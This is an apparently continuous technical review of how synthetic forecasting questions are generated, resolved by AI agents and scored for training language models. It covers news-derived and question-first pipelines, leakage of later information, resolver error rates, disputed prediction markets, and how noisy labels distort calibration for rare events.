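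Some of this gain may come from learning to reason at length and answer in the required format, rather than from better forecasting. This Llama model was chosen because it had not gone through reinforcement learning before, and it started from a low level. Qwen3-8B had already gone through reinforcement learning, and training it on 20,000 news questions raised its accuracy on the validation set only from 19.3% to 22.4%.

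### Rewarding a guess

The ordinary Brier score does not quite suit questions without a list of options. Chandak and colleagues instead give a right answer 1 − (1 − q)² points and a wrong one −q² points, where q is the probability the model reported for its answer. Scores range from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

This score is also proper because, if an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a probability q, the expected score is 2pq − q², which reaches its maximum of p² when q equals p. But p² is tiny for hard questions. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.0025 on average, hardly more than the zero points for answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero. A model trained on this score alone gave that response in about 40% of cases.

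The solution is to add one point for a right answer. This bonus does not depend on q, so the model should still report its true belief, but the same 5% guess now has an expected score of 0.0525. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Rewarding only right answers made the model so overconfident that its score fell below zero.

### How good is the trained model?

Chandak and colleagues made the final model, OpenForecaster-8B, by training Qwen3-8B on all 52,183 questions. They added about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus because the model needed them to stay competent in that format. They tested it on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025. The test questions came from Al Jazeera, Time, the Independent, Fox News and NDTV, none of which had supplied training questions.

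The model got 33% of the answers right. Its probabilities scored better than those of the far larger GPT-OSS-120B. It was more accurate than Qwen3-235B but somewhat less accurate than other large models, so part of its strength is calibration. Its calibration also improved on science and general-knowledge tests unrelated to forecasting.

OpenForecaster-8B had mixed results on questions from outside sources. On 86 questions from FutureX, a public forecasting benchmark, it had the highest accuracy of all models tested. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, it did better than the larger DeepSeek-R1 but clearly worse than GPT-OSS-120B.

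Ye and colleagues later repeated the recipe with newer articles and a stronger model, GLM-4.5-Air. They generated another 52,183 questions, this time about events from August 2025 to February 2026. They compared the result with training on their 1,028 Polymarket events, using one forecast date for each. The tests covered events from March to May 2026 (Brier scores again run from 0 to 2, and lower is better):

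| Training of GLM-4.5-Air | Forecast-Dojo accuracy | Forecast-Dojo Brier score | FutureX accuracy | FutureX Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| 52,183 news questions | 42.8% | 0.765 | 52.6% | 0.583 |
| 1,028 Polymarket events | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |

The news questions barely changed accuracy, and they improved the Brier score on one benchmark but worsened it on the other. Far fewer market events produced better results on every measure.

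This does not mean that a market event is as useful for training as 50 news questions, because the two models also trained under different conditions. The model trained on Polymarket had used the same search tools and the same kind of answer options as in the test. The model trained on news questions had learned to read a fixed set of passages, and in the test it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, against 12.4 for the untrained model. It also gave a single answer with a probability, and the Forecast-Dojo evaluation spread the remaining probability evenly over the other options, which can worsen the Brier score. Still, the large gains of small models in 2025 did not carry over to a stronger model that does its own research.

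### Old news

Newspapers often report an event weeks after it happened, or mention an old one in passing. The question then has a resolution date that is too late, and the one-month gap may no longer keep the answer out of the retrieved news. If a company chose a new chief executive in March and an article mentions this in June, the retrieval program may supply news from April that names the person.

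For the test set, Chandak and colleagues had a model with web search look for the earliest date on which each answer was known. Only about 70% of the question writer's dates were within a month of the date the model found. The researchers skipped this check for the training set because of its cost. If the training set has similar errors, the passages for a substantial share of its questions may come from after the event. Late reporting could also explain some of the benefit of background news, which raised accuracy on the validation questions by 9–18%.

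The problem also affects work that builds on the pipeline. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) adapted it to write 1,000 questions with numerical answers that resolve between September 2025 and January 2026. A model can answer two of its example questions without forecasting, because the answers were public before September 2025. One asks how many deaths in the June 2025 Air India crash were confirmed by October, but reports had given the toll of 260 by July. The other asks how much climate finance rich countries will agree to provide annually by 2035, but governments had already settled on $300 billion in November 2024.

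### Fewer publishers, short answers

The archive contains only what publishers allow it to collect. Reuters and the Associated Press, which are the first to report much of the world's news, have blocked its crawler because AI companies use such archives for training. Forbes and the Hindustan Times supplied more than three-quarters of the articles for OpenForesight, and the rest came from the Irish Times, Deutsche Welle and CNN. More outlets blocked crawlers in 2025. When Ye and colleagues repeated the method, three of their five sources were Indian newspapers. A pipeline that needs fresh articles for each new generation of models may have to draw them from an increasingly narrow range of sources.

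The format restricts the questions further. Names of people make up about 45% of the answers and locations another 20%. Many of the rest are teams, organisations, job titles or colours. This favours questions about who gets a post or where an event takes place, but it also allows trivia that nobody could forecast. One test question, which had passed a manual review, asks for the name of an AI voice service by the actress Donna D'Errico. The model guessed "Donna Voice" with a probability of 10%, but the right answer was "Call Donna D."

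Inflation rates, vote shares and casualty figures are missing because the pipeline removes numbers. Qin and Andriushchenko show that the method can also produce numeric questions. They ask for a range that should contain the true value with 90% probability, and score the range on its width and how far the true value falls outside it. So far these questions have been used only to test models, and they are hard. The best of 11 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained the true value 79.1% of the time. Chandak and colleagues see no clear way to grade forecasts that need longer answers, such as how a new government will change its foreign policy, even when the article describes what happened.

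## How are questions written before the answer is looked up?

In question-first generation, a language model writes a question about an event whose outcome it does not know, and a separate step finds the answer later, so the writer cannot build the answer into the wording. If a model forecasting in mid-June 2025 is asked who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July, it can infer that Ukraine is about to get a new one. Someone writing the question in June would more likely have asked whether the current prime minister would still be in office in August.

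Some systems write questions about events whose outcomes are not yet known. This rules out leaks of the answer, but the trainer has to wait for the outcomes. Others write questions from old news, so the trainer can look up the outcomes at once. The question writer must then not see anything from after the forecast date, and its training data should also end before that date.

### From 2,500 texts to 1,499 questions

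Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch wrote questions about events whose outcomes were not yet known. Between 27 September and 2 October 2025, their system generated questions that would resolve between 15 October and 31 December. They wanted to test forecasters, but the same method could produce questions for training.

Each question started from a seed, a text that suggests a topic. The seeds were 2,000 recent news articles and 500 long-term revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500. Without seeds, language models tend to propose overly broad topics or repeat the same few.

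An agent, a language model that can search the web, reads the seed, researches it and proposes up to seven draft questions. In early trials without web research, the models wrote questions that sounded plausible but made no sense. One was whether a space mission would take place by the end of 2025, although the mission had already been postponed to 2026. The models also invented sources for settling the questions. A model's knowledge of current events is months out of date, so it can't detect such mistakes by itself.

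A second agent turns each draft into a full question with background and resolution criteria. If the question is about a number, the background must give the current value, and the agent should set the threshold where the outcome is most uncertain. Ideally, a reasonable forecast would lie between 30% and 70%. The instructions also discourage questions that research hardly helps answer. For example, a forecaster asked about a magnitude 7 earthquake can do little more than look up how often such earthquakes occur.

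Four more agents then check every question. One grades its quality, one looks for ambiguity, and one judges whether an AI agent will be able to find the answer. A question needs the top grade from all three. The fourth agent makes a quick forecast to identify questions with an obvious answer. Bosse and colleagues planned to drop questions with forecasts below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were so few.

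Finally, a program groups questions with similar texts, and a language model looks for duplicates within each group.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Seed texts | 2,500 |
| Draft questions, each refined by an agent | 14,073 |
| Questions left at the end | 1,499 |

The checks and the removal of duplicates eliminated 89% of the questions. FutureSearch explains that recognising a good question is much easier than writing one, so it makes sense to write many and discard most of them.

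### How good are these questions?

Bosse and colleagues asked expert forecasters to rate 149 of the generated questions. The experts called 25 trivial or uninteresting and rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The paper lists 122 as accepted, but this is probably a misprint for 112, because the three counts add up to 159 and the paper gives the accepted share as 75.2%. The experts objected to about a quarter of the questions, although the AI checkers had given all 149 top grades.

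Another expert tried to settle 100 questions by hand and found three that needed to be annulled. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one, and the sources named in the criteria for the other two did not publish the necessary data. Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of about 4%, compared with 8% on Metaculus. Their 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the sample is too small to show that the system writes better questions than people do.

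Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues later reused the set in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* and removed another 82 questions. Some had ambiguous criteria or doubtful answers, and for others the outcome was knowable before the question was asked, even though the system writes questions about the future.

Stronger models score better on the questions, which suggests that the outcomes are not mostly chance and the recorded answers are not mostly wrong. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.179 (lower is better). Always answering 29%, the share of questions that resolved YES, would score 0.207. The two models were given different research summaries, but the pattern also holds among models given the same ones. When all three used GPT-5's research, Gemini 3 Pro did better than GPT-5 (0.149), and GPT-5 did better than GPT-5 Mini (0.155).

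More research also seemed to help. For 500 of the questions, GPT-5 researched and forecast three to five related subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results in its final forecast. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The additional research took place two days after the original, so a small part of the gain may come from newer information.

### Future-as-Label

Turtel and colleagues wrote their questions from old news. For each question, the system collects English-language news published up to a past date, which becomes the forecast date, and leaves out articles with missing or unclear timestamps. A question writer uses these articles to ask a yes-or-no question about an event that should resolve after the forecast date. The forecasting model also sees only these articles.

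The resolver, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then searches later news for the outcome. The system discards the question if the resolver isn't confident. Otherwise, it records the date of the earliest source that supports the answer as the resolution date.

Lightning Rod, the company that developed the method, gives the example of a January 2025 article about Capital One's planned purchase of Discover, another credit-card company. The article leads to the question of whether regulators will approve the deal by 31 March. They approved it on 18 April, so the answer is NO.

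The training set contains 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025, and the horizons range from days to several weeks. Turtel and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, with the log score as reward. They tested the model on 500 questions that the same system had generated for later dates and on 293 questions written by people on Metaculus:

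| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, Metaculus | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.243 | 0.218 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.248 | 0.229 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.191 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.198 | 0.104 | 0.060 |

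The trained model did better than an untrained model seven times its size. It also improved more on the Metaculus questions than on those from its own generator, so it did not just learn the quirks of the generated questions. Turtel and colleagues suggest that events on Metaculus may receive more news coverage, which gives the model more information.

These improvements look large partly because the untrained model barely beat the 0.25 that always answering 50% would score. A model can also gain a lot just by learning that most events do not happen. The paper does not give the share of YES answers, but it was 28.5% in the test set of the follow-up study on scoring rules, which used the same method. If the share was similar here, always answering 28.5% would score about 0.204 on the generated questions, almost as good as the trained model's 0.198. On Metaculus, where about 30% of yes-or-no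 questions resolve YES, a constant forecast would score about 0.21. The trained model's 0.179 is clearly better, so it probably did learn to tell likely events from unlikely ones on those questions.

Turtel and colleagues found a similar pattern in the follow-up study. When they trained GPT-OSS-120B with the Brier score, its calibration error fell by almost half, from 0.110 to 0.057, but its ability to rank events improved much less. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, the model gave the higher probability to the one that happened 72% of the time before training and 75% after.

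### Hiding the outcome from the writer

A system that writes questions from old news can let the outcome influence the question. Suppose its sources show that the British economy grew by 0.7% in the second quarter of 2026. It might ask whether growth will exceed 0.6% because that makes the result look close. A model trained on many such questions could learn to use the threshold as a clue to the answer.

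Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, use fixed rules to write questions without looking up the answers. Their system finds upcoming statistics, company results and central-bank decisions in calendars published before the forecast date, then computes each threshold from earlier data. For British growth in the second quarter, the threshold is 0.6% because that was the first published figure for the first quarter. For one-off events such as elections or drug approvals, an agent searches earlier news and writes the question. A second agent checks that the question was still open on the forecast date and reveals no later information.

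The first set has 287 questions, all with a forecast date of 1 July 2026. The system wrote 254 of them, and the rest come from Polymarket. The design called for writing questions before looking up the answers, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some questions were written with the outcomes visible.

The method also works outside the news. For *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote questions from pre-registrations, the plans that researchers file before they run a study. GPT-6 Astra reviewed the questions, and neither model received the finished papers. This produced 14,103 questions about numerical results from 39 papers, or about 360 per paper, so many questions must depend on the same experiment.

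### Announced plans and near deadlines

Bosse and colleagues noticed that one common type of question almost always resolves NO. These questions ask whether a government or another large institution will carry out an announced plan within the next three months, and large institutions usually take longer. Examples include deadlines for EU policies and the ratification of a labour agreement at Canada Post.

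News articles lead to such questions because they are full of announcements. The models in the study seem to have given the announcements too much weight. Their average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, although only 29% of the questions resolved YES.

Training on these questions can correct this optimism, but the answer is often NO because the deadline came too soon rather than because the plan failed. Regulators approved the Capital One deal less than three weeks after the deadline in the question. A model that learns to distrust announcements in general would be too sceptical when asked whether a plan will happen in the next two years.

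It would also miss cases where the plan succeeds on time. Liptay and colleagues describe two questions on which Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than their own, more accurate forecasting agent. A Nigerian university union had threatened an indefinite strike, and Opus gave a 72% chance of a nationwide strike lasting at least a week. The other agent gave 30% because negotiations were making progress, and the union did settle. In Brazil, the lower house had repeatedly scheduled but not held a vote on a recycling and reuse bill. Opus gave the bill a 30% chance of passing by the end of the year, the other agent gave it 70%, and it passed. To do well on both questions, a forecaster has to work out what the people involved want.

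### Harder questions for better forecasters

As forecasters improve, more questions become too easy for them to learn from. Developers in other areas of AI training address this problem by selecting generated questions based on how often the model solves them. *Autodata* (2026), a system that writes training questions on subjects such as law, uses the training method GRPO, in which the model learns nothing from a question if all its answers get the same score. *KARL* (2026), which trains agents to search document collections, drops questions that the model solves almost always or almost never.

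This filter would cause trouble in forecasting. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 events a 20% chance, and 20 of them happen. For those 20, every forecast is on the wrong side of 50%, so the questions look unsolvable. If the trainer drops them, only events that did not happen remain, and training pushes the forecasts towards 0%. If the trainer also drops the other 80 as too easy, the model gets no practice with unlikely events. A safer filter would use the forecasts but not the outcomes, for example by keeping questions on which the model's attempts differ.

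Results from Liptay and colleagues show how often the problem could arise. They had Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 200 difficult questions eight times each. All eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50% for 45% of the questions and on the right side for 18%. For the remaining 38%, the forecasts did not all fall on the same side. Some of the unanimous failures may have been reasonable forecasts of events that turned out surprisingly, but the outcomes alone can't show which.

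Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, make questions harder by looking for a forecaster's weaknesses. Their system writes new questions every day about events that will resolve soon. It analyses the forecasts that failed and gives the question writer instructions based on them. For a women's weightlifting final with a clear favourite, the original writer asked who would win, while the writer with the new instructions asked for the winner's total in kilograms.

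The same forecaster got 60% of the original questions right and 53% of the harder ones. Its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, so the harder questions were not simply unpredictable. Fine-tuning a model on them gave a Brier score only 1.6% better than fine-tuning on ordinary questions. Chen and colleagues note that the system finds wrong answers more easily than hidden weaknesses such as overconfidence.

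A hard question can have a probability far from 50%. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that strong forecasters differ least on the questions where the public is most uncertain, which is a drawback of the instruction to aim for 30% to 70%. FutureSearch's newer set has 1,907 questions, yet Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 are practically tied on it. The company plans longer horizons and more very unlikely events for its next sets. The Brier score is poorly suited to such events because it hardly distinguishes a forecast of 3% from one of 0.3%.

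### Cost, speed and risk

The two question-first designs differ from each other almost as much as they differ from answer-first generation:

| | OpenForesight | FutureSearch | Future-as-Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Answer-first, old news | Question-first, open events | Question-first, old news |
| Finished questions | 52,183 | 1,499 | 5,620, including 500 for testing |
| Source of the answer | The article behind the question | Web search after the event | Later news |
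| Time from writing to answer | None | Three to four months | No waiting for events |
| Main risk | The question gives away the answer | Nobody can find the answer | Later information reaches the writer, or the resolver makes a mistake |

Answer-first generation is cheap because one article supplies both the question and the answer. Chandak and colleagues paid about four cents per finished question. FutureSearch does not publish its costs, but it used one agent run per seed, one to refine each draft and four to check it. That adds up to about 73,000 runs, or 49 for each question that survived. Even at one cent per run, a question would cost 49 cents before anyone looked up its answer. Future-as-Label can use existing articles and avoids most of this research. Lightning Rod says it generated the whole training set for a later model in a few hours.

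Waiting for events is a bigger obstacle to training than cost. Chen and colleagues reduce the wait by asking only about the next day, but this excludes slower events. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* describes how to train without outcomes by having another language model grade the research and reasoning. The reward is then immediate, but it depends on the grader's assessment rather than on what happened.

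Old questions avoid the wait for an answer, but they are risky when the forecasting model does its own research, because it may find later information. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning*, had a model research resolved Manifold questions. When it could search the web freely, only 7% of 200 sampled research records contained no later information. A filter that removed undated pages and everything from the last three days before resolution raised that share to 88.5%. The remaining leaks came from pages with an early date but later content.

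Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by saving the research while the question is still open. Once the event has resolved, they can train the model on the saved evidence as often as they like. This teaches the model to judge evidence but not to search for it, and searching can matter a lot. In tests by Liptay and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.131 with its own research and 0.153 with research summaries from another system.

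## How are answers established automatically, and what do wrong ones do to training?

Questions from prediction platforms come with answers, and answer-first generation takes the answer from the article. In question-first generation, someone has to find out what happened. An expert resolved 100 of FutureSearch's questions by hand for Bosse and colleagues, and took an average of 13 minutes per question even with AI assistance. At that rate, 10,000 training questions would take about 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Developers therefore use AI resolvers, although these make mistakes.

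### Three agents and a tiebreaker

FutureSearch's resolver starts with three agents that run on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and search the web. Two have the same instructions, and the third has a different version. Each agent must interpret the resolution criteria extremely literally and try hard to find the source named in them. It then writes an argument meant to convince someone who has just lost money on the question, lists its searches and points out where it could be wrong.

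If the three Gemini agents agree, the system accepts their answer. They disagreed on 131 of the 1,499 questions, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 acted as tiebreaker. When two of the three agreed, Opus chose their answer 74% of the time. Overall, 436 questions resolved YES, 1,058 resolved NO, and the system annulled five.

The expert's answers to the 100 randomly chosen questions revealed four errors. One YES should have been NO, one NO should have been YES, and two questions should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The estimate is above 4% because the calculation starts by treating all error rates as equally likely. Checking 1,000 questions would narrow the margin to about 1.3 percentage points either way but would take about 217 hours.

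The resolver caught only one of the three questions that the expert would have annulled. The estimated annulment rate was 3.9%, compared with 8% on Metaculus. Part of this gap may arise because the generated questions ran for less than three months, while many Metaculus questions run for years, which gives a source more time to disappear.

At a rate of 3.9%, about 58 of the 1,499 questions should have been annulled, but only five were, all by Opus. The Gemini agents tend to rely on snippets in Google's search results without checking whether the criteria allow the source. One question asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list certain road-safety grants on its website between 15 October and 31 December 2025. Gemini looked at the current page, saw a "last updated" date within that period and gave an answer. Opus either recognised that it could not verify the answer or looked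 up old copies of the page in a web archive, depending on its instructions.

### Proving that nothing happened

To resolve a question NO, a resolver often has to establish that something did not happen. This is easy for prominent events. If the United States had attacked Greenland, every news site would have reported it.

Answers to obscure questions are much harder to establish. One question asked whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related people or organisations to its sanctions list between 15 October and 31 December 2025, under either of two executive orders. The Gemini agents took the lack of search results as evidence that this had not happened, and got the question wrong. A reliable answer requires searching the sanctions database itself, but most of the agents that Bosse and colleagues had used struggled to fill in forms, load content that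 appears only after a click, or extract a figure from a long PDF. They usually manage anyway because other websites repeat the same data.

Mistakes of this kind turn YES into NO, and they are most common for events that few people write about.

### Why agreement doesn't guarantee a right answer

Three agents that run on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. Agents that run on different models also share many mistakes. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta settled 1,189 Kalshi questions. All three received the same search results, at most ten pages per question, and each got 81% to 82% of the answers right. A majority vote was right 83% of the time, but would have been right about 91% of the time if the models' errors had been independent. When DeepSeek's model was wrong,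 Meta's was also wrong in 77% of cases. The majority vote made about 203 errors, and in 114 of them all three models agreed.

Missing evidence explains some of these unanimous errors. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host in season 51 of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but the search results listed only other hosts, so all three models answered NO. Another was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 by the end of 2025. It did, but the search returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and the models again answered NO.

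These error rates are much higher than FutureSearch's, probably in part because the models were weaker and could not search again. A second search for Powell's name might have settled the question.

Kota also let the models read each other's arguments and reconsider. Accuracy in this version was only 76%, which Kota attributes to persuasive wrong arguments. But the models changed just 88 of their 3,567 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. These changes can't explain a drop of seven percentage points, so the models' first answers must already have been worse in this version. The small number of changes also suggests that debate rarely corrects errors.

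### Disputed markets

Market answers can be wrong too. On Polymarket, a participant proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. The answer becomes final if nobody challenges it in time, and only disputed answers can go to a vote by token holders.

In May 2026, Polymarket traders bet on whether Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by the end of the month. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) reports that Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but did not disclose the sale until 1 June. The rules referred to the date of the sale, but Polymarket added a note that confirmation after the deadline did not count. The market resolved NO, backed by 98.6% of the voting power, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). A trainer who infers answers from final prices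 would therefore penalise a model for correctly predicting the sale.

Polymarket says that only 0.2% of its contracts have disputes that reach a vote, according to Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article. Even if all these votes were wrong, the error rate would be far below the 4.9% estimated for FutureSearch's resolver. But the votes deserve some suspicion, because in nearly one in five disputes over the past year, at least one voter had money at stake in the bet.

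Polymarket's data show which markets traders disputed, so a trainer can remove them. Predicting which markets will be disputed is harder. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave four models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of them disputed. The best model classified 57% correctly, hardly better than guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that most disputes come from late or conflicting reports rather than unclear wording. The Strategy case fits this explanation because "sell any bitcoin by 31 May" sounds unambiguous.

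Models did better at settling existing disputes. With web search, the best one agreed with the final ruling in 90% of 259 disputed markets. However, the only safeguard against using later information was an instruction not to, so some models may have found the ruling itself. Agreement with a ruling decided by vote also doesn't show that the answer was right.

### What the model learns from wrong answers

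Suppose that a resolver flips a share e of all answers at random, and that an event has a true probability p of happening. The resolver records YES if the event happens and the answer is not flipped, with probability (1 − e)p, or if the event does not happen and the answer is flipped, with probability e(1 − p). The total probability of a recorded YES is therefore e + (1 − 2e)p.

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for predicting the recorded answer, so the best probability to report is the chance that the resolver records YES. With an error rate of e = 5%, that chance is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 5.9% for an event with a 1% chance of happening. Out of 1,000 such events, about 10 happen, and the resolver correctly records YES for 9.5 of them on average. It also records YES for an average of 49.5 events that didn't happen, so 84% of recorded YES answers are wrong.

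Errors that come from missing evidence follow a different formula. If the resolver misses a share m of the events that happened and never records a false YES, the best report is (1 − m)p. The table compares the two cases:

| True chance | Best report if 5% of answers are flipped | Best report if 20% of real events are missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 14% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
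| 90% | 86% | 72% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 79.2% |

Randomly flipped answers train a model to move every forecast towards 50%. If the resolver instead misses events that happened, the model learns to lower every forecast, and forecasts for likely events fall by the most percentage points. A model can also learn which topics the resolver handles badly. If the resolver often misses additions to sanctions lists but never misses an election result, the model learns to give new sanctions probabilities that are too low, while its election forecasts are unaffected by these errors.

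Adding more questions does not solve this problem. The chance in individual outcomes averages out over a large training set, but a 5% error rate leads to a best report of 5.9% whether there are a thousand questions or a million. Testing doesn't reveal the problem either if the same resolver supplies the test answers, because it records YES for 5.9% of the events that the model puts at 5.9%. The Metaculus questions that Turtel and colleagues used as a second test set are a better check, since their answers did not come from the AI resolver that labelled the training data.

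### Why rare events suffer most

When a model forecasts 1%, a YES answer pushes the forecast up 99 times as hard as a NO answer pushes it down, under both the Brier and the log score. One false YES therefore cancels the effect of 99 correct NOs, compared with only one at a forecast of 50%.

Errors also make rare events harder to tell apart. With perfect answers, distinguishing events with a 1% chance from events with a 2% chance at two standard errors takes about 1,200 questions of each kind. If the resolver flips 5% of answers, the recorded frequencies are 5.9% and 6.8%, and the number of questions needed rises to about 5,900 of each kind. For events with chances of 40% and 60%, the same error rate raises the number needed by only about a quarter.

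*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* proves a related result for the log score. It compares a forecaster who reports the true probabilities with one who "clamps" them, raising any below a limit t to t and lowering any above 1 − t to 1 − t. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the resolver flips a share e of the answers, the best limit is t = 2e/(1 + 2e). With e = 5%, the limit is 9.1%, so for events that almost never happen, reporting 9.1% scores better than reporting the true probability.

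The limit is higher than 5.9% because the same value is used for all events with a chance between 0 and 9.1%. Their average chance is 4.55%, and flips raise the share recorded as YES to 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.0455 = 9.1%. Turtel and colleagues also limit their model's forecasts, to between 0.1% and 99.9%, for numerical stability. Within that range, wrong answers can still pull a 1% forecast up to 5.9%.

The damage barely shows in average scores. Forecasting 5.9% when the true probability is 1% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.049², or 0.0024, while typical scores are between 0.13 and 0.25. But an insurer who relied on that forecast would charge about six times what it should.

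The 5% flip rate in these examples is probably too high for FutureSearch's resolver, because only two of the four errors in the human check were flips. The other two were on questions that had no right answer. With a 2% flip rate, the best report for a 1% event is about 3%. Real errors are also not random. A resolver is unlikely to report an American attack on Greenland that never happened, so forecasts of prominent rare events should be distorted less than the formula suggests. The risk is greater for obscure events, where the resolver may misread a secondary source or miss the event.

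### Correcting or discarding doubtful answers

In principle, a trainer who knows the error rate can undo the errors' effect on training. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, corrected the rewards while training models on reasoning tasks, using separate rates for wrong answers the checker accepts and right answers it rejects. This improved the models.

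If answers are flipped at random, the trainer can correct a forecast by subtracting the error rate e from the reported probability and dividing by 1 − 2e. With an error rate of 5%, this turns 5.9% back into 1%. But the correction works for rare events only if the trainer knows e very precisely. Assuming 4% instead of 5% gives 2.1%, and assuming 6% gives a negative probability. FutureSearch's interval for the error rate, 1.6% to 9.8%, is far too wide.

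Trainers more often discard the doubtful cases, as Turtel and colleagues do. In Kota's results, the majority vote was wrong on 17% of all questions, but on only 2% of the 563 questions where the three models agreed and their average confidence was above the median. If these errors were random flips, keeping only those 563 questions would lower the forecast that scores best on average for an event with a 1% chance from about 18% to 3%.

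However, this filter discards 53% of the questions, and those it keeps are not a representative sample. The models disagreed on 13% of the sports questions but 24% of the political ones. A vote weighted by the models' confidence got 93% of sports answers right, compared with 58% for questions about companies. The filtered training set will therefore probably contain a larger share of sports questions and a smaller share of questions about companies. The filter also misses errors that all the models make confidently, and 12 of the 563 answers were still wrong.

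*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of AI betting on Kalshi, excludes all markets on whether someone will mention a particular word or topic in public. Language models forecast these much worse than other questions. The study also drops a market whose answer depended on which AI leaderboard the exchange chose to consult. A bettor can reasonably avoid both kinds of question, but excluding them from training removes some of the questions on which the model has the most to learn.

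Sending doubtful cases to a person would keep more of them. Checking the 131 questions on which FutureSearch's agents disagreed would have taken about 28 hours at 13 minutes each, compared with 325 hours for the full set. This would have missed the mistakes on which all three agents agreed, so a trainer would also need to check a random sample of the unanimous answers.

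## What can be gained from templates, reworded questions and other synthetic writing?

A program can use a template to write thousands of questions about numbers in a public database, then look up the answers without an AI resolver. Language models can write extra questions to go with a market dataset, turn existing questions into their opposites or combine them, and write new ones from hospital notes and company filings. Most of these methods add questions much faster than they add independent outcomes. The main exception is writing questions from documents such as hospital notes, because these record events that neither newspapers nor markets cover.

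### One sentence, thousands of questions

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, introduced a public test of AI forecasters that takes some of its questions from prediction platforms and generates the rest from five data sources:

| Source | Questions in 2024 | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests | 3,220 | Will Sri Lanka have more protests in the 30 days before the resolution date than in an average 30 days of the past 360? |
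| Yahoo! Finance | 509 | Will this share price be higher on the resolution date than on the forecast date? |
| Wikipedia | 428 | Will this chess player's rating rise by the resolution date? |
| FRED, a database of economic statistics | 166 | Will the euro short-term interest rate have increased by the resolution date? |
| DBnomics, used here for French weather data | 52 | Will the average temperature at this station be higher on the resolution date than on the forecast date? |

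The second form of the conflict questions is whether the number of events will be more than ten times the sum of the average and one. Adding one prevents a single riot in a peaceful country from counting as a tenfold increase.

The benchmark asks each of these questions for eight resolution dates, from a week to ten years ahead. Adding another question takes almost no work, and no one has to interpret a news report to resolve it. The answer can still change, because databases revise their figures and the benchmark uses the latest ones.

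The drawback of templates is repetition. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) includes a question about whether Mont-de-Marsan will be warmer on a later date than on 26 October 2025. It was warmer on 2 November but not on 25 November or 24 January. To answer such questions, a forecaster needs to know little more than that French winters are cold. In the same paper, only five of 20 questions about an increase in conflict events resolved YES. A plausible reason is that violence comes in bursts, which raise the average above the level of a typical month. A model could therefore do fairly well by learning one probability for the whole template. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* objects that large parts of ForecastBench measure skill at predicting a few specific time series rather than general judgment.

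### When a thousand questions count as twenty

The answers to template questions also tend to depend on the same unexpected events. Suppose a trainer asks whether each of 500 American shares will rise, using the same forecast date for all of them, and the stock market then slumps. Most answers are NO, and training pushes the model's forecasts down hundreds of times because of one event.

A formula from survey statistics shows the cost. If n questions have an average correlation of r between their outcomes, they carry as much information about an average as

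n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent questions. The reason is that the variance of a sum includes one term for each question and another for each ordered pair of questions. With n questions there are n(n − 1) such pairs, so even a small correlation adds up. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses the same divisor to calculate how many more students a trial needs if it assigns whole seminar groups instead of individuals.

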